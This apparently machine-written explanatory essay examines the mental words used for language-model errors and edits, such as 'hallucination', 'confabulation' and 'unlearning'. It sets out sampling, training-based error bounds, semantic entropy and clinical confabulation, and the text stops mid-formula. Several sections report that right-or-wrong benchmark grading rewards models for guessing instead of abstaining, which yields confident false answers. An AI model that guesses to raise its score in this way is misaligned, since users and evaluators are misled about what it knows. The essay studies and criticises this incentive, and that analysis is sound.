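# Words for language model errors and training edits: what "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "unlearn" imply, and what the mechanisms show

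## What a word for a model's error can claim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as ChatGPT put one behind a chat window so that the continuation reads as a reply. Some replies are false, and may include a wrong date, a court case that never took place, or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Researchers, journalists and the companies that build these programs mostly describe such output in mental words, meaning words whose ordinary use presupposes a mind. They say that the model "hallucinated", "confabulated" or "bullshitted". They also use mental words for changes to a model. An engineer who changes one so that it stops reproducing a private document will say that the model has "unlearned" or "forgotten" it. Whether these words suit the things they name depends on how a language model works.

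### How a language model produces an answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then puts those numbers through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights, or parameters, used in these steps stay the same whatever the user types. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them, according to *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, by the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024). The activations are the intermediate results, which the program computes afresh for each input. A false answer comes about in the activations of one run, whereas "unlearning" and similar edits change the weights and so affect every later run.

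The series ends in one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far ends with two surnames and an open bracket, and only three tokens can come next, the years 2014, 2016 and 2011, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first rises to 87% and the last drops below 2%. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. The same question can therefore produce 2014 one time and 2016 another. Each drawn token also becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so a surname drawn by chance affects the title that follows.

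The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, a procedure runs the program over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This lowers the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the program gave the actual next token. Nothing in that average depends on whether the text is true. True statements that many documents repeat become probable, which is a large part of why the models are right as often as they are. But some content does not fit the general patterns well, and Pantsar and Fabry write that mistakes there "are bound to happen".

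Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on much less material, often with people judging the model's answers. According to Pantsar and Fabry, developers want it to produce fluent language, accurate answers and no harmful content. Accuracy is therefore an aim at this stage, though human judges can favour it only where they can check it.

A false answer is therefore not usually a bug. To a programmer, a bug is software behaving differently from how its developers intended, and a model that gives a false answer has most likely run exactly as intended. Pantsar and Fabry assume that this is typical but don't test it. They suggest the looser engineering word "issue", for a known limitation that developers try to reduce but don't expect to eliminate.

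Because a model's billions of weights and activations can't be interpreted directly, researchers who try to explain its output from the inside look for features, which are directions or single units in the activations that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as its being in French or containing a scientist's name. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together produce some behaviour. The better evidence for either comes from intervention, in which the researcher strengthens or switches off the feature and checks whether the output changes as expected. This test is needed because a unit that becomes active at scientists' names might not affect the output.

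### One invented citation, described three ways

In a made-up case, someone asks a model with no search tool for a study of sleep in honeybees. The model outputs a citation for "Sleep loss and route memory in honeybees" by Keller and Osei (2014), including the name of a real journal and volume and page numbers, but the article does not exist.

A purely behavioural description of this error is that the model's output contained a reference to an article that appears in no index and not in the journal's own contents. Anyone with the transcript and a library login can check this description, and it commits nobody to a view of how the reference came about. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a paper on how people and language models produce errors between them, uses a behavioural term, "referential errors", for fabricated or wrongly attributed sources. The other entries in its list show how easily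 descriptions of behaviour get mixed with claims about causes or minds. "Completion-level errors" are defined as plausible but incorrect word choices that result from token-level biases, which is a claim about causes. The definition of "semantic errors" describes the model as misinterpreting a meaning, which, taken literally, only a mind could do.

The second description is of the mechanism, meaning the computation that produced the reference. In the honeybee case, there is more than one possibility. Perhaps the training text held nothing relevant, and the model assembled the citation from patterns common to citations, choosing a likely surname, then a likely year, then a title made of words from the question. Or perhaps the training text included a real study of bees and sleep, and the weights carry some trace of it that this wording of the question failed to bring out. The transcript is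 the same either way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tries to sort wrong answers along this line. If an answer stays wrong through every change of prompt, random seed and temperature, the paper calls it "confabulation" and attributes it to absent or inaccessible memory. If the model has the relevant information and still gets the answer wrong, the paper calls it a "semantic illusion", after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" though they know it was Noah. Rerunning the question measures whether the answer stays wrong, but the cause remains a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges. An answer could also stay wrong because nobody tried the right prompt.

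A third description credits the model with a mental state, by saying that it remembered an article that never existed, believed the article was real, or meant to pass off a fake. Each of these claims goes beyond describing the computation, and neither the transcript nor a list of features shows whether it is true. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also call for separating observable performance from claims about the underlying capacities. They allow that a system's performance may support "as-if" talk of memory or goals, but they treat whether the system has more than that as a separate question, to be answered for each capacity.

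English grammar makes it very easy to slide from the first description to the third. Freire and colleagues give the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb alone presents the program as a speaker. They hesitate to call this a cause of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things, and claim only that it could strengthen the habit. Some speakers use mental words without claiming anything about mental states. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any, because doing so often predicts its behaviour well. A mental word used this way still describes behaviour, provided that speaker and listener both know it is meant that way.

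A term from psychology can describe a model's outputs without implying that the model works or feels as a person does. *Before the Word* (2026) starts from the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a name but feels sure of knowing it. The study looks for something comparable in small language models and defines it by measurable outcomes: the model fails to produce the name but selects the description that matches it. The paper lists what it did not measure, including the feeling of knowing, and limits the comparison to "a pattern of outcomes and nothing else". It withdraws even this limited comparison for one model, Qwen, which had 65 items in the failure group and named only 30 correctly. Qwen's failures may come from trouble with the answer format or from general weakness at the task.

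### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

McDermott (1976) raised this worry long before language models existed. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* criticised artificial intelligence researchers for sloppy habits of thought, and the criticism that lasted concerns names. A programmer can give part of a program any name without changing how it runs. McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He called such names wishful mnemonics. The researcher who does this assumes what the research was supposed to establish, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", in a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and then see whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

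Mitchell, a computer scientist, found the habit still common 45 years later. Her examples included an IBM executive's announcement that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a description by the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, of the point in a match at which it "thought" it would win. She also criticized the names of tests. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset has done so only on that dataset, which covers a narrow version of the skill and may allow statistical shortcuts. She objected to "machine learning" as well, arguing that something learned in the human sense should be usable in new contexts, and that in machines it often was not. The systems she had in mind are at least five years old, so that verdict may be out of date, but the form of her objection is still useful because it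 draws a testable consequence from the word.

Mitchell herself raises the objection that experts use these words as shorthand and know that Watson does not read as people do. She answers that the public and the press do not know this, and that the shorthand also influences experts without their noticing. The first claim is easy to believe. For the second she offers telling quotations but no experiment. She does not want to ban analogy. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop that she opened, records her view that thinking in analogies is natural and central to intelligence. The mistake is to conclude, without looking closely, that the machine's "reading" is much like a person's.

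McDermott was writing about names for abilities that designers hoped for, but a word for a failure can also imply an ability. "Hallucinate" implies that the model perceives at other times, and "confabulate" implies that it has a memory with gaps. His criticism applies directly to "unlearning", which, like "UNDERSTAND", names the result that the designers want. Whether the procedure achieves that result is an open question. The labels that researchers give to features need the same caution. A unit labelled "known author" should be treated as if it had a neutral name, such as G0034, until an intervention shows what it does.

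### When a metaphor fails

McDermott's advice shifts the burden of proof but gives no test for a bad name. Pantsar and Fabry propose one in a preprint that had not yet been reviewed. They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson developed. On this theory, a metaphor maps things from a familiar source domain onto a less familiar target domain. People who say "I'm a little rusty today" use what they know about machines to convey something about a mind. A metaphor succeeds if it helps the listener understand the target better.

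A metaphor can fail, they argue, in three ways. First, the source and target may be too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill. Second, there may be no workable mapping between them. A mapping can leave many things in either domain unmatched and match one thing to several, but even by this loose standard, they know of no good account of what matches what in "mathematics is poetry". Third, the source may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, since religions disagree about hell and most people know more about life than about hell.

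In their analysis, "hallucination" fails on every count. The source is unclear because researchers agree on little about hallucinations beyond a working definition, roughly a perceptual experience without a stimulus. The likeness is missing because only a system with conscious perceptual experience can hallucinate, and they see no evidence that chatbots have such experience. The mapping fails because hallucination belongs to perception, whereas printing a sentence is language production, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action.

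"Confabulation" has somewhat different faults, though its definition is also disputed. Narrowing the word to false memories of one's own past would settle the definition, but the word would then not fit a chatbot, which has no personal past to misremember. Many philosophers and psychologists now think people also confabulate to make sense of events that matter to them, and nothing suggests that a chatbot does this. "Bullshit" has a clearer source in Harry Frankfurt, who used it to mean speech indifferent to the truth. Pantsar and Fabry object that even its milder form presupposes a speaker with an agenda. The stronger form requires an intention to mislead, and they say its defenders supply one only by substituting intentions that users ascribe to the program or those of the company that built it.

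The likeness test, as they apply it, looks too strict. They count "rusty" as a successful metaphor for a skill, even though a mind differs in kind from a machine and feeling rusty has nothing to do with corroded metal. "Rusty" works because it leads listeners to the right inferences: the skill has been out of use, it is slower than it was, and practice will bring it back. A word for a model's error should be judged the same way, by what a listener will infer from it and whether that is true. Their mapping objection comes closest to this test and is stronger for it, since "hallucination" directs attention to what goes into a system when the trouble may lie in how the output is composed. Their reply to the complaint that ordinary speakers only ever meant the everyday sense is weaker. They answer that everyday concepts also vary from person to person, but the studies they cite are about "vision",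 "pain" and "lying", not "hallucinate", "confabulate" or "unlearn".

They prefer plain terms such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These terms are safe because they describe only behaviour, but for the same reason they don't identify the cause of an error. The honeybee citation is wrong whether the model had no relevant information or could have cited a real study, and the two cases need different fixes. Telling them apart requires a mechanistic description, which names the computation, training process or weight change responsible.

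Any mental word for an error or an edit raises four questions. What behaviour does it describe, and would two people with the same transcript agree on when it applies? What mechanism does it lead a listener to expect? Do experiments, including those that look inside the model, find that mechanism? If they don't, what wording would describe the same behaviour without implying that mechanism?

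## "Hallucination": errors described as false perception

"Hallucination" entered computing as a name for something programmers wanted. Eric Mjolsness used it in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a review of how researchers define the word, traces an early use to image processing in 2000. "Face hallucination" means turning a small, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. A program that enlarges a picture from 16 by 12 pixels to 128 by 96 has to produce 12,288 pixels from 192. The small picture doesn't contain that much information, so the program fills in detail typical of faces. The eyelashes it draws may not match the real face, but they can make the picture more useful.

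"Hallucination" took on a negative meaning once researchers applied it to text. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it in a blog post about a small text-generating network that had produced a wrong citation link. In 2017 Koehn and Knowles described translation programs whose output was often fluent but unrelated to the source sentence, and "hallucination" became a usual name for that failure. Researchers working on automatic summaries used it for statements that the source document didn't support. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet a dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023. The radiology news site AuntMinnie repeated a claim that the chatbot sense began with a New York Times article in February 2023, but that usage is several years older.

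Broadly, these programs all fill gaps in their input with whatever was typical of the examples they were trained on. People wanted this when enlarging photographs but not when translating text. Some still want it in text. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) proposes picking out the invented content that might be useful, since nobody can get rid of all of it.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

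A translation or summary can be checked against its source text. Output that contradicts the source, or that the source doesn't support, is a faithfulness error. Output that contradicts facts about the world is a factuality error, whatever the source contains. Researchers also divide errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that isn't in the source.

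Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error. A summary that adds the price of a dose, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic error and a faithfulness error, but no factuality error if the price is correct. If the article had printed the wrong year, a summary that repeated it would contain a factuality error but no faithfulness error.

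Most questions to a chatbot come with no source text, and the definitions have shifted to allow for this. Cossio and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) both define extrinsic errors as output inconsistent with the training data or with reality. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper, gives a miscount as an example of an intrinsic error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, output 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt itself shows that the word has one. The correct price in the Ebola summary is a hallucination under the older definition but is not an error under the newer one.

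Papers also disagree about how broadly the word applies. The lecture notes by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, apply it to any false information a model outputs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also includes output that is unsupported but not necessarily false. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a hallucination is an answer that places an invented species in a real group when the prompt allowed "NA". The study tested 57 models on 200 made-up names and reported rates from 0.5% to 92%. Those rates are useful for comparing the models on this task, but they can't be compared with a "hallucination rate" for summaries.

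*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the narrowest definition here, and one of the more useful. It separates hallucinated code from code with an ordinary bug by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it relies on. By this test, a wrong boundary in a sorting routine is a bug, but importing a library that nobody ever published is a hallucination, because debugging can't create the library. Two people with the same code should mostly agree on how to classify it, though Dasu and colleagues acknowledge borderline cases, such as a real library used for the wrong purpose.

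Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases, found 333 records that defined "hallucination" for language models, and concluded that the word has no consistent definition. Even within translation, they found definitions as varied as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". They prefer terms such as "fabrication" and "hasty generalization", and are wary of "delusion" and "confabulation" because, like "hallucination", these words are linked to mental illness.

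Tembine (2025), in *Machine Mirages*, goes much further and lists 34 kinds of error under that heading. They range from "delusion" and "hallucination" to "accent bias" and "overfitting", an established engineering term for fitting the training examples too closely. Tembine reasonably argues that each kind needs a mathematical definition before anyone uses its name, but chooses the umbrella terms less carefully. Tembine also calls these errors "computational pathologies" and describes a pathology as a deviation from healthy functioning, so the term implies that the machine is malfunctioning before anyone has examined it.

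### The objections to the word, and a reply

Calling a false answer a "hallucination" suggests that the model misperceived something. It also suggests that the model wasn't working as it normally does, since most of what people perceive is really there.

The first expectation is wrong for a model that answers from its weights alone. The invented honeybee citation doesn't come from misreading the question. Much like Pantsar and Fabry, Østergaard and colleagues object in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that an AI system has no sensory perception. They add, as Maleki and colleagues report, that its errors come from data and prompts. The objection has less force against a program that reports a bicycle in a photograph that doesn't contain one, because the program does take in an image and its output doesn't match it.

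Østergaard and colleagues also object that the word ties a machine's faults to a symptom of schizophrenia, which may set back efforts to reduce the stigma of mental illness. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton made the same complaint in an August 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported by AuntMinnie, and proposed "confabulation" instead. Teva Brender, the physician whose article had prompted the letter, agreed that "hallucination" should be dropped but had doubts about the replacement. The objection about stigma would hold even if models did perceive things, because it depends on how readers react to the word. Maleki and colleagues mention this harm only as a possibility.

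Tshilidzi Marwala objects that the word also lets developers escape responsibility. In the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), he argues that it makes a predictable failure sound like a glitch in an emerging consciousness, so the fault seems to lie with the machine. He would call the error a prediction error or a "data-driven fabrication".

Researchers can reply that "hallucination" is now a technical term with its own definition, and that calling a program a "virus" has misled few people about biology. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "hallucinate" in 2023. Kalai and colleagues use the word throughout while noting that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". This is a fair answer to the perception objection when specialists are talking to each other, although it is weakened by their not having agreed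 on a definition. It doesn't address the objection about patients.

### Why ordinary training produces false answers

Kalai and colleagues keep the word, but their mathematical argument about pretraining undermines its second implication, that a false answer is a lapse from normal functioning. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they posted the preprint in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature* the following April, keeps the central theorem and adds an experiment.

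In the preprint's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it output "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the true date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model's probabilities were spread over many dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would still appear even if the training text contained no falsehoods. Their proof compares generating valid text with a second task, Is-It-Valid, which is to label a given text as valid or as an error. Half the texts to be labeled are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible errors.

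Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let $|E|$ be the number of plausible errors and $|V|$ the number of valid texts. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it labels wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the probability that those texts really have.

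The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. If the rule labels an error valid, the model must generate it with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice its share of the test. The two subtracted terms allow for valid texts to which the model gives too little probability.

The bound can be tight, as it is for a birthday that never appears in the training text. Excluding "I don't know" as an answer, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the valid date, but that date makes up half the test, so the rule misclassifies half the test. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364 - 0$, or 99.7%, and the model's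 actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

A large $\delta$ would make the bound useless. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a large $\delta$ and makes no errors. But pretraining tends to drive $\delta$ towards zero. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would lower the average of $-\log p$ that pretraining minimises. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up close to calibrated. The argument therefore covers base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may well undo the calibration.

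### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters where valid texts are hard to tell from errors. A model can learn to spell a word from patterns in other words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that wasn't in its training data. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be new.

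Suppose that the training text gives people's birthdays 100 million times, and that 20 million of these mentions are the only one for that person, perhaps in an obituary. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday questions of the same kind will concern somebody whose birthday the training text never gave. For those people, the model can only draw a date, which will nearly always be wrong. A calibrated base model should therefore err on about 20% of the questions. The preprint's theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is slightly weaker:

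$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the once-seen share, $N$ is the number of mentions, and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to a single question. With $\delta = 0$, the example gives $0.2000 - 0.0055 - 0.0145 = 0.18$, so the model errs on at least 18% of the questions. With only 10,000 mentions, the third term would be about 0.9, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee because the lower bound would be negative.

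The theorem simplifies the facts by assuming that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with one way to write it. Its broad prediction still looks right for country capitals, which appear many times in any large body of text and which models rarely get wrong. The prediction works less well for references. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues concede that authors and journals mention most publications repeatedly, so few of them should be once-seen facts. Yet invented references are a notorious fault. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The honeybee citation may be an error of that sort, which the theorem doesn't explain.

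Dasu and colleagues found results that fit the wider distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. They gave 17 models 270 programming requests, most of which were impossible to satisfy as stated. When a request called for a mathematically impossible algorithm or had contradictory requirements, models with at most 7 billion parameters produced hallucinated code 84% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. When a request named a plausible library or feature that didn't exist, the rate fell only from 88% for the smaller models to 61% for the larger ones. Whether a library exists under a given name is about as arbitrary as a birthday. The models caught misspelled library names 86% of the time but went along with correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time.

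If the account is right, a false birthday is an expected result of ordinary training, which supports Pantsar and Fabry's untested assumption that such errors are not usually bugs. The proof does not involve any fault in how the model takes in the question. It applies to an arbitrary set of errors, a choice the *Nature* version makes explicitly to avoid disputes over definitions, so the mathematics does not need the word "hallucination". Because the account is statistical, it predicts that errors will occur but does not identify which circuit produces any one of them.

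It also doesn't make errors inevitable, although other researchers have claimed that they are. Cossio sets out a theorem by Xu and colleagues, who define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the single correct output for a given input. For any computable model, they construct a function that defines the correct answers and differs from the model's output on at least one input, however long the model is trained. Kalai and colleagues counter with a program that has a database of questions and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that errors aren't inevitable, since models can abstain.

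Most of this dispute comes from the definitions. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a mismatch like any other, so their theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, so a model that is allowed to decline can avoid falsehood. However, their preprint cites proofs by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text cannot avoid all invalid output and still produce the full range of valid output.

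### Grading that rewards guesses

Fine-tuning could train a model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason not to do this thoroughly, because benchmarks, the standard tests they compete on, mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the zero points for "I don't know".

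Take two models that both answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 50. The second guesses and gets five of them right. Right-or-wrong grading gives the first 50 points and the second 55, although the second has also produced 45 false answers. The *Nature* version reports a real case from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher there than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini often abstained. (GPT-5-mini is also awkward for Marwala, who wrote that these systems have no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know".)

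The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, it should lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, gain one for a right answer and get none for abstaining. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. The preprint gives 2 by mistake, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of such rules in open models, uses the corrected value. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. The model that abstained still has 50 points, while the one that guessed now has $55 - 45 \times 3 = -80$.

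Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams, but "bluff" is also a mental word, since a student who guesses is usually aware of not knowing. The argument about grading requires only that a model's chance of being right varies between questions and that training can make the model abstain more often when that chance is low. Whether models do so is a separate question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of success well.

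### Tests of a stated penalty

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to test whether stating the rule would make a known remedy for false answers look worth adopting. With the remedy, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the remedy and then with it.

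| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

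Under ordinary grading, in the first column of scores, the remedy lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about the ranking would leave it out. When the prompt states the rule, the remedy raises every score. The comparison without a penalty is less direct because the remedy there is a different procedure, in which the prompt tells the model never to abstain and the second step therefore picks the better of two answers. With a penalty of 1, the remedy helps whether or not the prompt mentions the rule. Stating the rule also raises scores without the remedy, most visibly for Grok 4, which goes from 0.02 to 0.22.

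The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows that the new grading would favour an existing remedy. Because it did not train any model under that grading, it does not show that developers who adopted the grading would end up with more truthful models.

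A model might also abstain more often just because the prompt mentions "I don't know", whatever the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* controls for this with a prompt that offers "I don't know" without any points, and by wording the same threshold in several ways. *I-CALM* (2026) awards 0.4 points for abstaining and deducts one for an error, so answering scores better on average only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. It then asks the model for its best guess anyway, to check whether the withheld answer was right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties as high as 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

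Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that all such tests are limited because people who ask a chatbot for a birthday rarely state how sure it should be before answering. A model that abstains when it should if the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers may still invent a date if the prompt doesn't.

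## "Confabulation": errors described as filled gaps in memory

"Confabulation", the word that Joseph Thornton proposed in place of "hallucination", is a clinical term for a symptom that mostly follows brain damage or disease. A patient gives a false account without intending to deceive and without noticing that it is false. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of confabulation, describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of his brain. He reports correctly that he is married and has four children. When a questioner asks how long he has been married, he fills the gap in his memory with "4 months", though it is 30 years. When the questioner asks how he can have four children after four months, he defends his answer by claiming that they were adopted, though they are his biological children.

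Most confabulations are ordinary. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) report that bizarre or fantastic ones made up less than 5% of the confabulations in the studies behind their classification. Usually the patient mistakes a habit or a repeated event for a single occasion. One 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, said that her illness had begun with a sore throat so bad that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Her account would sound normal to a listener who didn't know her age and diagnosis.

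The idea that confabulation fills gaps in memory dates back at least to 1901, when the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", which, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, seems to compensate for a missing memory. But a gap isn't enough to produce the symptom. Dalla Barba and La Corte write that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and with it all memory of personal events, don't confabulate. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, disputes their account of the anatomy and argues that even people with extremely severe amnesia can confabulate.

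Schnider also explains confabulation without relying on gaps. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a burst blood vessel in the brain, kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own. He thinks that people like her have lost an early brain process that marks which memories belong to the present. To test this, he showed patients a series of pictures, asked them to point out repeats, and then ran the same pictures again. In the second run every picture looks familiar, so patients have to judge whether they have already seen it in that run or only in the earlier one. Confabulating patients falsely claimed many more repeats in later runs, while amnesic patients who didn't confabulate kept up their performance. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* reports no consensus on the causes, classification or even definition of confabulation.

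### The case for borrowing the word

Doctors and psychologists began recommending "confabulation" for chatbot errors within a year of ChatGPT's release. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to "hallucination" because language models don't perceive anything. They argue that a model reconstructs information from learned patterns and gets details wrong, much as a confabulating patient does. Their table lists as an advantage that "confabulation" doesn't imply consciousness, and its only listed drawbacks are that fewer people know the word and that it is less evocative. A psychologist's blog post, *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* (2023), adds that patients confabulate both in answer to direct questions and spontaneously, and that a model may likewise invent a fact the user requested or an extra detail nobody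 requested.

The word also has support outside medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers it because he regards confabulation as a normal feature of human memory. In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the word for false content that a system states confidently.

"Confabulation" drops the false perception that "hallucination" implies, but it may not imply less overall, because it implies a memory, a gap in that memory, and a narrator who fills the gap in good faith. Smith and colleagues define confabulation as producing a false memory "that is not intended to deceive". A doctor learns something about Henry from that condition, because Henry could have lied, but the condition is informative about a program only if the program could also have had an intention. Their other condition, that the false details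 "are not recognized as such", similarly presupposes something that might have recognised them.

Smith and colleagues also extend the analogy to brain anatomy. Because confabulation often follows damage to the right half of the brain, they compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone and a human supervisor to the missing right one. They then propose using the brain's division into connected parts as a guide for designing AI systems. They offer no experiment for any of this, and they read a lot into a word whose main attraction was that it implied less than "hallucination".

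de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation" for language models, but they limit the likeness to observable behaviour. Since a model has no personal past to remember, they take a "gap" in it to be a limit of its training data or of what its weights encode. They also exclude errors that a model picked up from false statements in its training text, since such a model is "simply misinformed". Even the behavioural likeness is loose, because patients mostly confabulate about their own lives, while people mostly ask chatbots about the world. There are closer cases. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a woman, AB, whose confabulation extended to general knowledge.

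### Wrong and arbitrary: semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave "confabulation" an operational definition, one that can be applied by measurement. They use the word for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choice of tokens. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, in response to the same prompt. They exclude misconceptions that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and false answers given in pursuit of a reward.

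To measure arbitrariness, they ask the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

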